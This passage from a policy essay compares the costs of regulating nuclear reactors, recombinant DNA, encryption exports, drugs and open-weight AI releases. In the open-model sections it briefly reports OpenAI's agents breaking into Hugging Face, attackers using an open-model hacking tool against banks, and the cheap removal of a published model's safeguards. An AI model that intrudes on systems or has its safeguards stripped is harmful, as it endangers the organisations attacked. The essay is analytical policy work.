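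Savings from building the same design repeatedly might not show up when different designs are analyzed together, so the team looked separately at the four most common standard reactor designs. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

The team then used a government database that split the cost of one type of Westinghouse plant into 61 parts. Between 1976 and 1987 the reactor design stayed the same, yet 72% of the increase in cost came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules can raise these expenses even though the money does not go on safety equipment. For example, paying engineers to redraw a plant is an indirect cost, even if a new rule was the reason for the redrawing. The 72% figure therefore does not show that regulation was only a small factor. The 1988 edition of the database put the spread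 of safety regulations, codes and standards first among its explanations for the rise in indirect costs. It also described designers overreacting to new rules, crews redoing finished work, and managers preoccupied with inspections.

Workers also became much less productive. The amount of steel and concrete they installed per hour fell by 40–50% between 1976 and 1987, with a steep drop just after Three Mile Island. The equivalent measure for the whole American construction industry fell by about 14%. According to interviews at the time, nuclear construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. They often had to wait for materials or tools, and crews from different trades got in each other's way. In a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools, which are mostly a failure of management, accounted for 27% of the unproductive time.

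To estimate the effect of safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues built a more detailed model of the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. But this figure covers only one building, whose direct costs were just 3–4% of a plant's total cost. It also depends on the team's judgement, because productivity fell for several reasons that they could not measure separately. And it leaves out safety's effect on design. For example, when Westinghouse introduced a cooling system that works without operators, the steel shell had to be made five times as thick. The company chose this design partly for safety and partly to make the plant simpler, so only some of the cost is due to regulation.

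The Vogtle plant in Georgia used this newer design and the newer licensing route, which should have avoided the worst problems of the 1970s. The NRC had certified the design in 2006, but it later required new reactors to withstand the crash of a large airliner, so Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building and get the revised design certified in 2011. The two reactors began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original $14 billion estimate. At Vogtle and its abandoned sister project in South Carolina, crews installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in the industry's guidelines. The late rule change did some damage, but it cannot explain why the work was that slow.

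### France, South Korea and the dispute over costs abroad

If costs had risen everywhere as they did in America, the technology itself would be the likely cause. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) tested this with data on 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors ever built. It compared "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in America, and in some periods they fell. The researchers concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology.

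Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power. Other researchers soon challenged the study. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay. This is a serious problem if the aim is to learn what nuclear power costs, since the plants in the interest table all have an overnight cost of $2 billion, but one ends up costing nearly twice as much as another. Koomey and colleagues also accused the team of selecting data and ignoring problems with the French figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that almost no independently checked cost data are available for Japan, South Korea or China, where reactor builders usually supply the numbers.

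The French record is useful despite these doubts. A single state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 reactors of a few standard types, most of them in little more than 15 years. Costs still rose, but by perhaps 2–4% a year, far less than in America. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research finding that French costs fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly, while new designs raised them. The newest French reactor, Flamanville 3, had a new design and inexperienced builders. It joined the grid in December 2024, 12 years late, at about four times its original budget. French costs rose without an accident like Three Mile Island, which suggests that American costs would also have risen somewhat without one.

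South Korea has the best cost record. Lovering and colleagues estimate that its overnight costs fell by roughly half between the early 1970s and 2008. It began with imported reactors, then settled on its own standard design and kept building. The Breakthrough Institute also credits long production runs of a mature design for results in South Korea and China (*Not Dead Yet*). But low costs may sometimes reflect weak checks. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and the country had to shut several reactors while workers replaced the parts.

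Both countries license reactors and require containment buildings, so cheaper nuclear construction is possible under safety regulation. But they also differ from America in many other ways, including state ownership and fewer chances for opponents to go to court. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much America would have saved by changing its rules alone. The comparison does help explain why standard designs failed to reduce American costs. American utilities bought the same reactor but built a different plant around it each time, and the rules had usually changed by the time they started the next one.

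### One set of rules for every size of reactor

The FDA sorts medical devices into classes by risk, but the NRC has had no comparable system for power reactors. It treats small research reactors more leniently, and within a plant it applies its strictest quality standards only to the parts that matter for safety. But most of its requirements for power reactors were written for large, water-cooled designs of around 1,000 megawatts. A company proposing a much smaller reactor had to meet those requirements or argue for exemptions one at a time.

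NuScale, an Oregon company, was the first to get a small modular reactor design certified by the NRC. The design put up to 12 reactors of 50 megawatts each in a shared pool of water, which would cool them in an emergency without pumps or outside power. NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, but the certification did not take effect until early 2023. The company said that its application, which ran to about 12,000 pages, took more than two million hours of work and cost over $500 million.

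Some of that effort went into rules that did not fit the design. The NRC's table of minimum staff, for example, did not cover a control room that ran more than two reactors, so NuScale had to build a simulator and test whether six operators could safely run 12. NRC rules already allowed reactors this size a smaller emergency zone than the standard 10 miles, but this lighter tier was of little use to a company that had to work out how to qualify for it. The NRC had no approved method for calculating the smaller zone until it accepted NuScale's in 2022.

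A fixed cost also adds more per kilowatt when reactors are small. Spending $500 million adds about $45 per kilowatt across ten 1,100-megawatt reactors, and $1,000 per kilowatt across ten of NuScale's 50-megawatt reactors. Regulation accounts for only part of this cost, because some of the money paid for engineering the company would have needed anyway. But the difference shows why lighter requirements for smaller reactors could matter even if the safety standard stays the same.

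NuScale's first project, however, ended because too few towns signed up to buy its power, not because of licensing. A group of utilities in the western states had planned to build six of NuScale's larger, 77-megawatt reactors in Idaho. Between 2021 and early 2023, the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the expected price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. NuScale and the utilities blamed higher interest rates and inflation in materials such as steel and copper. They cancelled the project in November 2023. If this one plant had borne the entire $500 million cost of certification, that would have been about 5% of its total cost. The NRC approved the 77-megawatt reactor in May 2025, in under two years, but NuScale still had no reactor under construction in the United States.

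### Faster licences since 2024

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with support from both parties, lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews. It also directed the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power and not restrict it unnecessarily. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further, setting an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and ordering the NRC to rewrite most of its rules.

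The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final in October 2026. It lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have authorised, though applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A second rule sets schedules for hearings that used to take years (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Most should now take about a year, and hearings will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application. In November the NRC limited the role of its independent safety committee to new and especially important questions, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

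The hearing rule removes waiting time without changing what a company has to prove, much as the FDA did when it hired more reviewers. Narrowing the committee's role is riskier, because it removes a second opinion on designs the staff consider familiar. In July the NRC proposed a larger change, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described it as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

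The NRC already issues licences faster. In September 2026 it gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, a permit to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). In November it gave a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow a permit to build four 80-megawatt reactors at Long Mott in Texas. This was the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year, according to the NRC (2026).

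The Long Mott design also shows the NRC beginning to match its requirements to the risk. Each grain of fuel has a coating that traps radioactive material even at very high temperatures, and the developers expect an emergency zone of 400 metres instead of the usual 10 miles, as World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports. The smaller zone would cover about 1/1,600 of the area, so a reactor could operate next to a chemical factory without an evacuation plan for the surrounding towns.

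But neither company has started to build. The Tennessee Valley Authority has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who will pay, because it does not want its customers to bear the whole cost of a first-of-its-kind reactor. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and its plant would not start up until the early 2030s. A reactor of the same type as Clinch River's is already under construction in Canada.

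These delays suggest that the wait for a permit was not the main obstacle for either project. Regulation may still matter, because the rules also affect what a reactor costs to build, which worries both companies. Both projects have only a construction permit and will need a separate operating licence before they can load fuel. The same two-step process left owners in the 1970s with expensive plants they had no permission to run. That risk will be lower this time if the companies finish their designs before they pour much concrete, as Dow says it intends to do. Nobody can yet judge whether the faster reviews missed anything, because none of these reactors has run.

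### How much of the stall regulation explains

Regulation was probably a secondary cause of the collapse in orders after 1973. Utilities had about twice as much spare capacity as they wanted, and borrowing was becoming expensive, so most would have stopped ordering reactors even if the rules had stayed as they were in 1965. Regulation had contributed to rising costs, which made the decision easier.

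Regulation did much more damage to plants already under construction. The comparison with coal plants suggests that about half of the 1970s cost increase had causes specific to nuclear power. Productivity also fell sharply after Three Mile Island at plants whose reactor design had not changed, which also points to the new requirements. No study has measured regulation's share of the increase for whole plants, and no single figure would be right because delay and interest interact. But this evidence makes it hard to argue that the share was small.

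The stall continued long after the surplus of power stations had gone. By then a new reactor cost far more than a gas-fired plant, partly because of the rules and partly because American builders had lost whatever skill they had. The innovation-or-death argument has force here, because a rule that makes a technology too expensive for 20 years also disperses the people who know how to build it, and relaxing the rule later does not bring them back.

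The worst damage seems to have come from when and how the NRC made its demands. It changed requirements after builders had poured the concrete, and it did not decide whether a plant could run until the owner had spent nearly all the money. Applying large-reactor rules to small reactors raised costs and added little safety. There is much less evidence against the basic requirements. The expensive containment building at Three Mile Island is the main reason the accident did not become a disaster for the people living nearby.

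An AI law could repeat the NRC's mistakes. If developers needed approval before release, and officials could change the tests after a company had spent $1 billion on training, the company would be in much the same position as the owner of a finished reactor without an operating licence. Fixing the tests before training starts would avoid this, but regulators might then have to approve a model even if they discovered a danger halfway through training. The current laws in California and New York don't create this problem, because neither requires a licence to train or release a model. Anyone who cites nuclear power as an argument against these laws should have to identify the clause that works like a backfit or a second licence.

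## Estimating what limits on open release would cost

Rules on medicines and reactors are imperfect guides to the cost of limiting open release, because nobody can copy a stent or a power station for free. Two American rules from the last century covered things that spread more easily. One limited work on genetically altered microbes, which can reproduce, and the other exports of encryption software, which anyone can copy.

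### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice a gene from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research.

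The guidelines were tiered, with riskier experiments requiring higher levels of containment. There were four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory run with care, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. There were also three levels of biological containment, each requiring bacteria less able to survive outside the laboratory than the level before. NIH prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins. The guidelines were mandatory for laboratories that took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

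Few American laboratories had P4 rooms, so scientists who wanted to clone the genes of tumour viruses had to wait roughly two years. In 1978 a Harvard team went to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England to clone the human insulin gene, but cloned a rat gene instead because rat DNA had contaminated its samples. The young company Genentech and its partners avoided the strictest requirements by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. Their bacteria made human insulin that year, and the FDA approved it in 1982.

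Meanwhile, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious there than in the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in January 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980. Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose council had halted the higher-risk experiments for several months, became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

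The guidelines did not halt genetic engineering, but nobody knows what cancer researchers would have found with two more years. NIH could start strict and relax later because the microbes stayed in the laboratory while scientists measured the danger. A government could do the same with unpublished model weights, but it could not tighten the rules later for models already released.

### Export limits on encryption

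Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, the only software they could easily export had weak keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. The 128-bit keys sold within the United States had about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

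Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the weaker version in eight days using spare computers. Intelligence agencies and police wanted the limits so they could keep reading the messages of foreign governments and criminals. Software companies replied that they would lose sales to foreign rivals and their customers would be less safe. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the limits.

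Few people now defend the American export limits on encryption. The mathematics was already public, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The limits therefore cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. They also made ordinary users less safe, even after the rule ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old, weak export-grade keys, which some software still accepted.

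The evidence on the other side is incomplete, because intelligence agencies do not publish what they learned from weakly encrypted messages. The case is also only partly relevant to AI, because encryption is mainly a defensive tool. In addition, a few programmers could write a strong encryption program from published papers, whereas a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so if a rule removes one supplier, fewer foreign ones can replace it.

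Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma also point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that past limits on code covered narrow functions such as encryption or unlocking DVDs, while some AI proposals would stop the open release of whole frontier models, whatever people use them for. A limit that broad could cost far more than the encryption rules did. They count California's SB 1047 among these proposals because they think developers could not have met its requirements after releasing a model openly. That reading fits the bill's early drafts better than its final text.

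### Testing the claims made for open models

The July 2026 letter from Nvidia and other companies, many of which profit from open models, claimed that these models bring cheaper products, more research, more competition and better defence against attackers. The claim about prices is the easiest to check. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for openness, puts the best open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a broad index of ability, at 30% of the list price. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August had published weights. But OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the share of open models.

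The savings are also recent. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. They say nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

List prices leave out the work of running a model. In Mozilla's survey of developers, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed ones, and 27% of developers named high computing costs as a problem. Prices can also rise, as they did in August, when DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

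The best-known examples from research mostly involve models that no frontier law would cover. Nobel and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Wildbook, which recognises individual animals in photographs. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori and a model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. All of these models fall far below 10²⁶ operations.

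A more relevant example is Meta's open Llama 3.1, which suggested diagnoses about as well as leading closed models in a test on complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to another company. Llama 3.1 was also below the threshold, but its successors may not be. Scientists who study how models work internally also need the weights of the most capable models, and paid access to a model's answers is a poor substitute.

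Competition from open models limits what closed companies can charge. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which they say would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. Customers would benefit from lower prices. If a rule removed this competition, part of the customers' loss would be a gain for OpenAI and Anthropic, so an estimate of the cost to the whole economy should leave that part out.

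The evidence on whether open models help defenders is mixed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the model-sharing platform used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. To show that the defence depended on published weights, Delangue would need evidence that a closed model could not have done the same job.

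Attackers use open models too. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press accounts that the report cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### Where the $8.8 trillion comes from

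Andreessen Horowitz's figure for the value of open source comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research. The economists used the amount of code in each of the most widely used open-source packages to estimate how much work it would take to rewrite, then priced that work at programmers' wages.

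Rewriting every package once would cost $4.15 billion. The $8.8 trillion figure is the cost if every company that uses a package had to write its own copy, as Nagle explains in a passage quoted in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*. It is about 2,100 times as large because it counts the same work once for each company.

The larger figure is the loss if nobody shared or sold a replacement. But some companies would write a package once and sell it to the rest, so the actual loss would be far smaller. The total also depends heavily on a few parts of the data. Willison (2024) quotes the paper's finding that 5% of open-source developers created 96% of the value, and heise's *Harvard study* reports that software written in one language, Go, accounts for more than $5 trillion.

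Applying the same method to model weights would greatly overstate the loss. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and 10,000 companies use it. If each had to train its own copy, the bill would be $1 trillion. Almost all of them would instead pay for a closed model or use a slightly worse open one. If this cost each company an extra $50,000 a year, the loss would be $500 million a year. A rule on future releases would also let companies keep using every model already published.

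No good estimate exists for open models specifically. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effects of open models, so they had to infer a benefit from research on related subjects. One such study projected that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. The three authors favour more caution about releases, but expect open models to bring similar kinds of benefits.

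### Making a real estimate

An adviser can make a rough estimate in four steps:

1. List the models the rule covers, including those that developers are likely to publish in the next few years.
2. Find out how much of the use of open models they account for. Download counts can mislead, because they treat all models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others.
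3. Ask what each group of users would do instead, and what they would lose by it.
4. Check whether foreign developers would publish equivalent models, and whether the rule would let people use them.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Companies and universities in a country spend $10 billion a year on running open models. A proposed rule would stop the release of the most capable ones, which account for 20% of that spending, or $2 billion.

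| What users would do instead | Current spending | Loss per dollar of current spending | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a smaller or older open model | $1 billion | $0.20 in worse results | $200 million |
| Pay for a closed model at twice the price | $600 million | $1.00 in higher bills | $600 million |
| Use supervised access for vetted researchers | $200 million | $0.25 in delay and restrictions | $50 million |
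| Give up the work | $200 million | $1.00 in benefits beyond what the work cost | $200 million |
| Total | $2 billion | | $1.05 billion |

Users would lose $1.05 billion a year, about a tenth of what they spend on open models. If half of the increase in their bills became profit for companies in the same country that sell closed models, the country would lose $750 million a year.

Foreign models could change the result. If foreign developers published equally good models and 80% of users switched to them at no cost, users would lose only $210 million. But criminals could download those models too, so the rule would prevent much less harm. If the government then banned companies from using foreign models, law-abiding users would again bear the full cost, while criminals would ignore the ban.

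The loss could also grow if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models became more capable. The rule might then cover 50% of spending after three years, and the annual loss would be about $2.6 billion. The estimate also leaves out products that nobody has thought of yet. Opponents can reasonably argue that this omission is large, and they could support the argument by listing recent products that depended on the weights of the most capable models and could not have used a paid service.

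Real data exist on the fallback to other open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

By that measure, an effective ban on Chinese models would set American users of open models back by 84 days. This figure excludes any difference in price or in how well Ergo suits their work. A ban in November would have set them back further, because Amazon didn't publish Ergo's weights until 1 December. Such an estimate can therefore become outdated within weeks.

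### The risk that a release adds

Removing a published model's safeguards can be cheap. The House report puts the cost at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing for a recent model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for an innocent purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. The original developer cannot repair the altered copies.

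None of this shows how much harm a particular release would do. That depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. A new model may add almost no risk if criminals already have an equally capable open model, but a great deal if it is the first that can reliably break into hospital computers.

Open models have been catching up with the best closed models at hacking. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, which came out in June, was four to seven months behind, while earlier open models were six to ten months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Barry's analysis, found that open models have lagged by an average of only four months across all abilities since January, so they seem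 to trail further in hacking than in general.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI also warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. During those months, only customers accepted by a closed company can use the most advanced hacking abilities, and the company can watch what they do. A closed model's abilities are therefore not "already available" in the way that an open model's are, so comparing a new open model with closed ones understates the marginal risk of releasing it.

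Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in harm. Suppose every new open model raises the number of successful attacks by 10% over the model before it. Each developer can truthfully claim that its release adds little, but after ten releases the number of attacks has risen by 159%. Comparing each release with a world that has no open models would instead blame it for harm that earlier models already make possible. A regulator could track both the increase from the latest release and the total increase since a fixed date.

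### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows marginal risk unusually clearly, because the company measured the same model with and without a precaution. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

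Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
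| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker with the released model is still much better equipped than one with K3, and might restore some of the missing skill by retraining the model on security material.

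The precaution does not seem to have made the model much worse for ordinary users. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Measuring the exact loss would require the score of the version without the cuts.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said its aim was not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Moonshot justified the release partly by noting that closed models at least three months old were still ahead. Closed models are the wrong comparison, for the reason given above. A better defence is that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model with a higher score, was already available, so K3.1 Pro probably added little to what attackers could do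 on tasks of this kind.

The company also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, including old programs that few people inspect. Finding flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them, so removing security material probably made the model less useful for these checks too.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to more people in steps and checks for problems before each one. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and released the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had built and published a similar model.

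A developer today could first sell access to a model on its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers and defenders, and finally publish them. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system of this kind, in which developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are controllable.

Supporters of open release can object that people haven't agreed on what evidence would be enough, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards, a developer may never be able to prove that its risks are under control, and a temporary hold could become permanent. Open models also lose value quickly while their release is delayed. If they are already four months behind closed models, a six-month hold would put them ten months behind, and many users would switch to closed models.

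People who worry more about misuse can object that the early stages may reveal little. Customers who use a model on the developer's servers cannot remove its safeguards, so their behaviour does not show what criminals will do once they can remove them. Testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do.

The benefit of a hold also depends on competitors. If a foreign company will publish an equivalent model in four months, a twelve-month hold gives defenders only four months to prepare. After that, the hold mainly hurts the developer that obeyed it. A regulator could reduce this problem by ending a hold automatically once an equally capable open model is available, though critics would say this lets the least careful developer determine when everyone else can release.

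### Judging each component separately

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight parts rather than classing the whole system as "open" or "closed". The parts include computing power, data, source code, weights and the records of how the system performs. A legislature could require developers to publish test records, leave training code alone, and limit only the weights of the most dangerous models. Companies already decide separately which parts to release. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Moonshot changed its data so that it could publish another component.

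This approach can make a rule less burdensome, but only for people who can use the parts that stay open. A startup that wants a cheap model needs the weights, and test records will not replace them. The parts also affect one another, as Nobel and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that withholds its weights but publishes its data, code and training methods may give a well-funded rival most of what it needs to build an equivalent model. Separate rules for eight components would also be harder to follow than a single rule, especially for small developers.

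### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

Some proposed limits concern who made a model more than how dangerous it is. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

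The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They also found that no American open model could compete on price and performance, which supports the claim that removing the Chinese models would be expensive. But the chairs say the low prices depend partly on state investment and subsidised computing, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If prices rise, a ban would cost users less than today's prices suggest.

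The report compares the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about buying habits, but a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them on its own computers whatever China does. The report also says that replacing a model can take months of work, not years.

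The greater dependence is on future versions. The report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and in October China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malicious software. An adviser who assumes Chinese open models will always fill the gap left by an American rule should therefore also estimate the loss if they do not.

The chairs' twelve recommendations are narrower than a general ban. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, requiring a list of the models inside a product, and starting an American open-weight initiative. The bar would not affect most of Airbnb's or DoorDash's use of Chinese models. Its cost would depend on how many contractors use them, which is hard to determine because companies can rename and adapt a model before building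 it into other products.

*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release for the report, says the committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

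Supporters of open release can object that a ban on contractors would raise costs before American substitutes are ready. That objection weakened eleven days after the report, when Amazon published Ergo, though Ergo was still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who worry about misuse object instead that an American procurement rule would not have affected the attacker in South Korea, and that criminals can strip the safeguards from an American open model as cheaply as from a Chinese one.

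## Setting the cost of delay against the harm prevented

Limits on open release mostly cost users money, but critics of slow regulation say that slow rules also lead to deaths. Marc Andreessen calls such deaths a form of murder in his manifesto, and people who want to slow AI down worry about them too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, yet he argues for slower development. A rule causes deaths when it holds back something that would have saved people, but releasing something dangerous can also kill, so a legislature has to compare the two harms.

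### Two kinds of error

A regulator can allow something useless or harmful, which statisticians call a Type I error, or hold back something good, a Type II error. A drug agency could eliminate the first error by rejecting every drug, or the second by approving every drug. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter standard means fewer bad approvals but more good drugs rejected. Collecting more evidence reduces both errors, but patients have to wait while it is collected.

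Regulators have reason to fear approving a bad drug more than holding back a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from a free-market foundation, points out that when a bad drug reaches patients, newspapers can identify some of the victims and blame the FDA. When the agency holds back a good drug, the dead lie in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. A paper from the Mercatus Center, which also favours free markets, argues that fear of blame has led the FDA to demand certainty that products will do no harm.

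This explains why a regulator might be too cautious, but not by how much. The FDA also faces pressure in the other direction, because Congress has given it deadlines and companies lobby for approvals. With AI, the people who lose from delay may be the more visible group, since a company that has to postpone a model can publicise its losses, while nobody can name the victims of a disaster that has not happened. Legislators may therefore be too lenient until a disaster happens, and then become too strict.

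### Matching strictness to the disease

Companies usually design a drug trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that this chance should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, but only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on deaths and disability among the Americans who had it, and gave pancreatic cancer 0.71. Using the same method, they scored the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07. So rejecting a drug that works is about ten times as bad for each patient with pancreatic cancer as approving a useless one with side effects. They also counted the harm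 of the trial itself, since each extra volunteer delays an effective drug for everyone else. Then they searched for the trial size and approval threshold that would do the least total harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
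| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Suppose companies test 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer, and half of them work. With a conventional trial that has a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, regulators would approve 90 of the working drugs and two or three of the useless ones. With the trial in the table, they would approve 99 working drugs and 28 useless ones. Patients would get nine more drugs that work and about 25 more that do not, which is a good exchange if missing a working drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

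The usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and too lenient for the other five, so a general complaint that the FDA is too cautious is only partly right. The exact percentages depend on the economists' rough assumptions that half of all drugs work and that a useless drug does the same amount of harm whatever the disease. The economists also left out some effects of a lower standard, such as giving companies less reason to develop drugs that clearly work.

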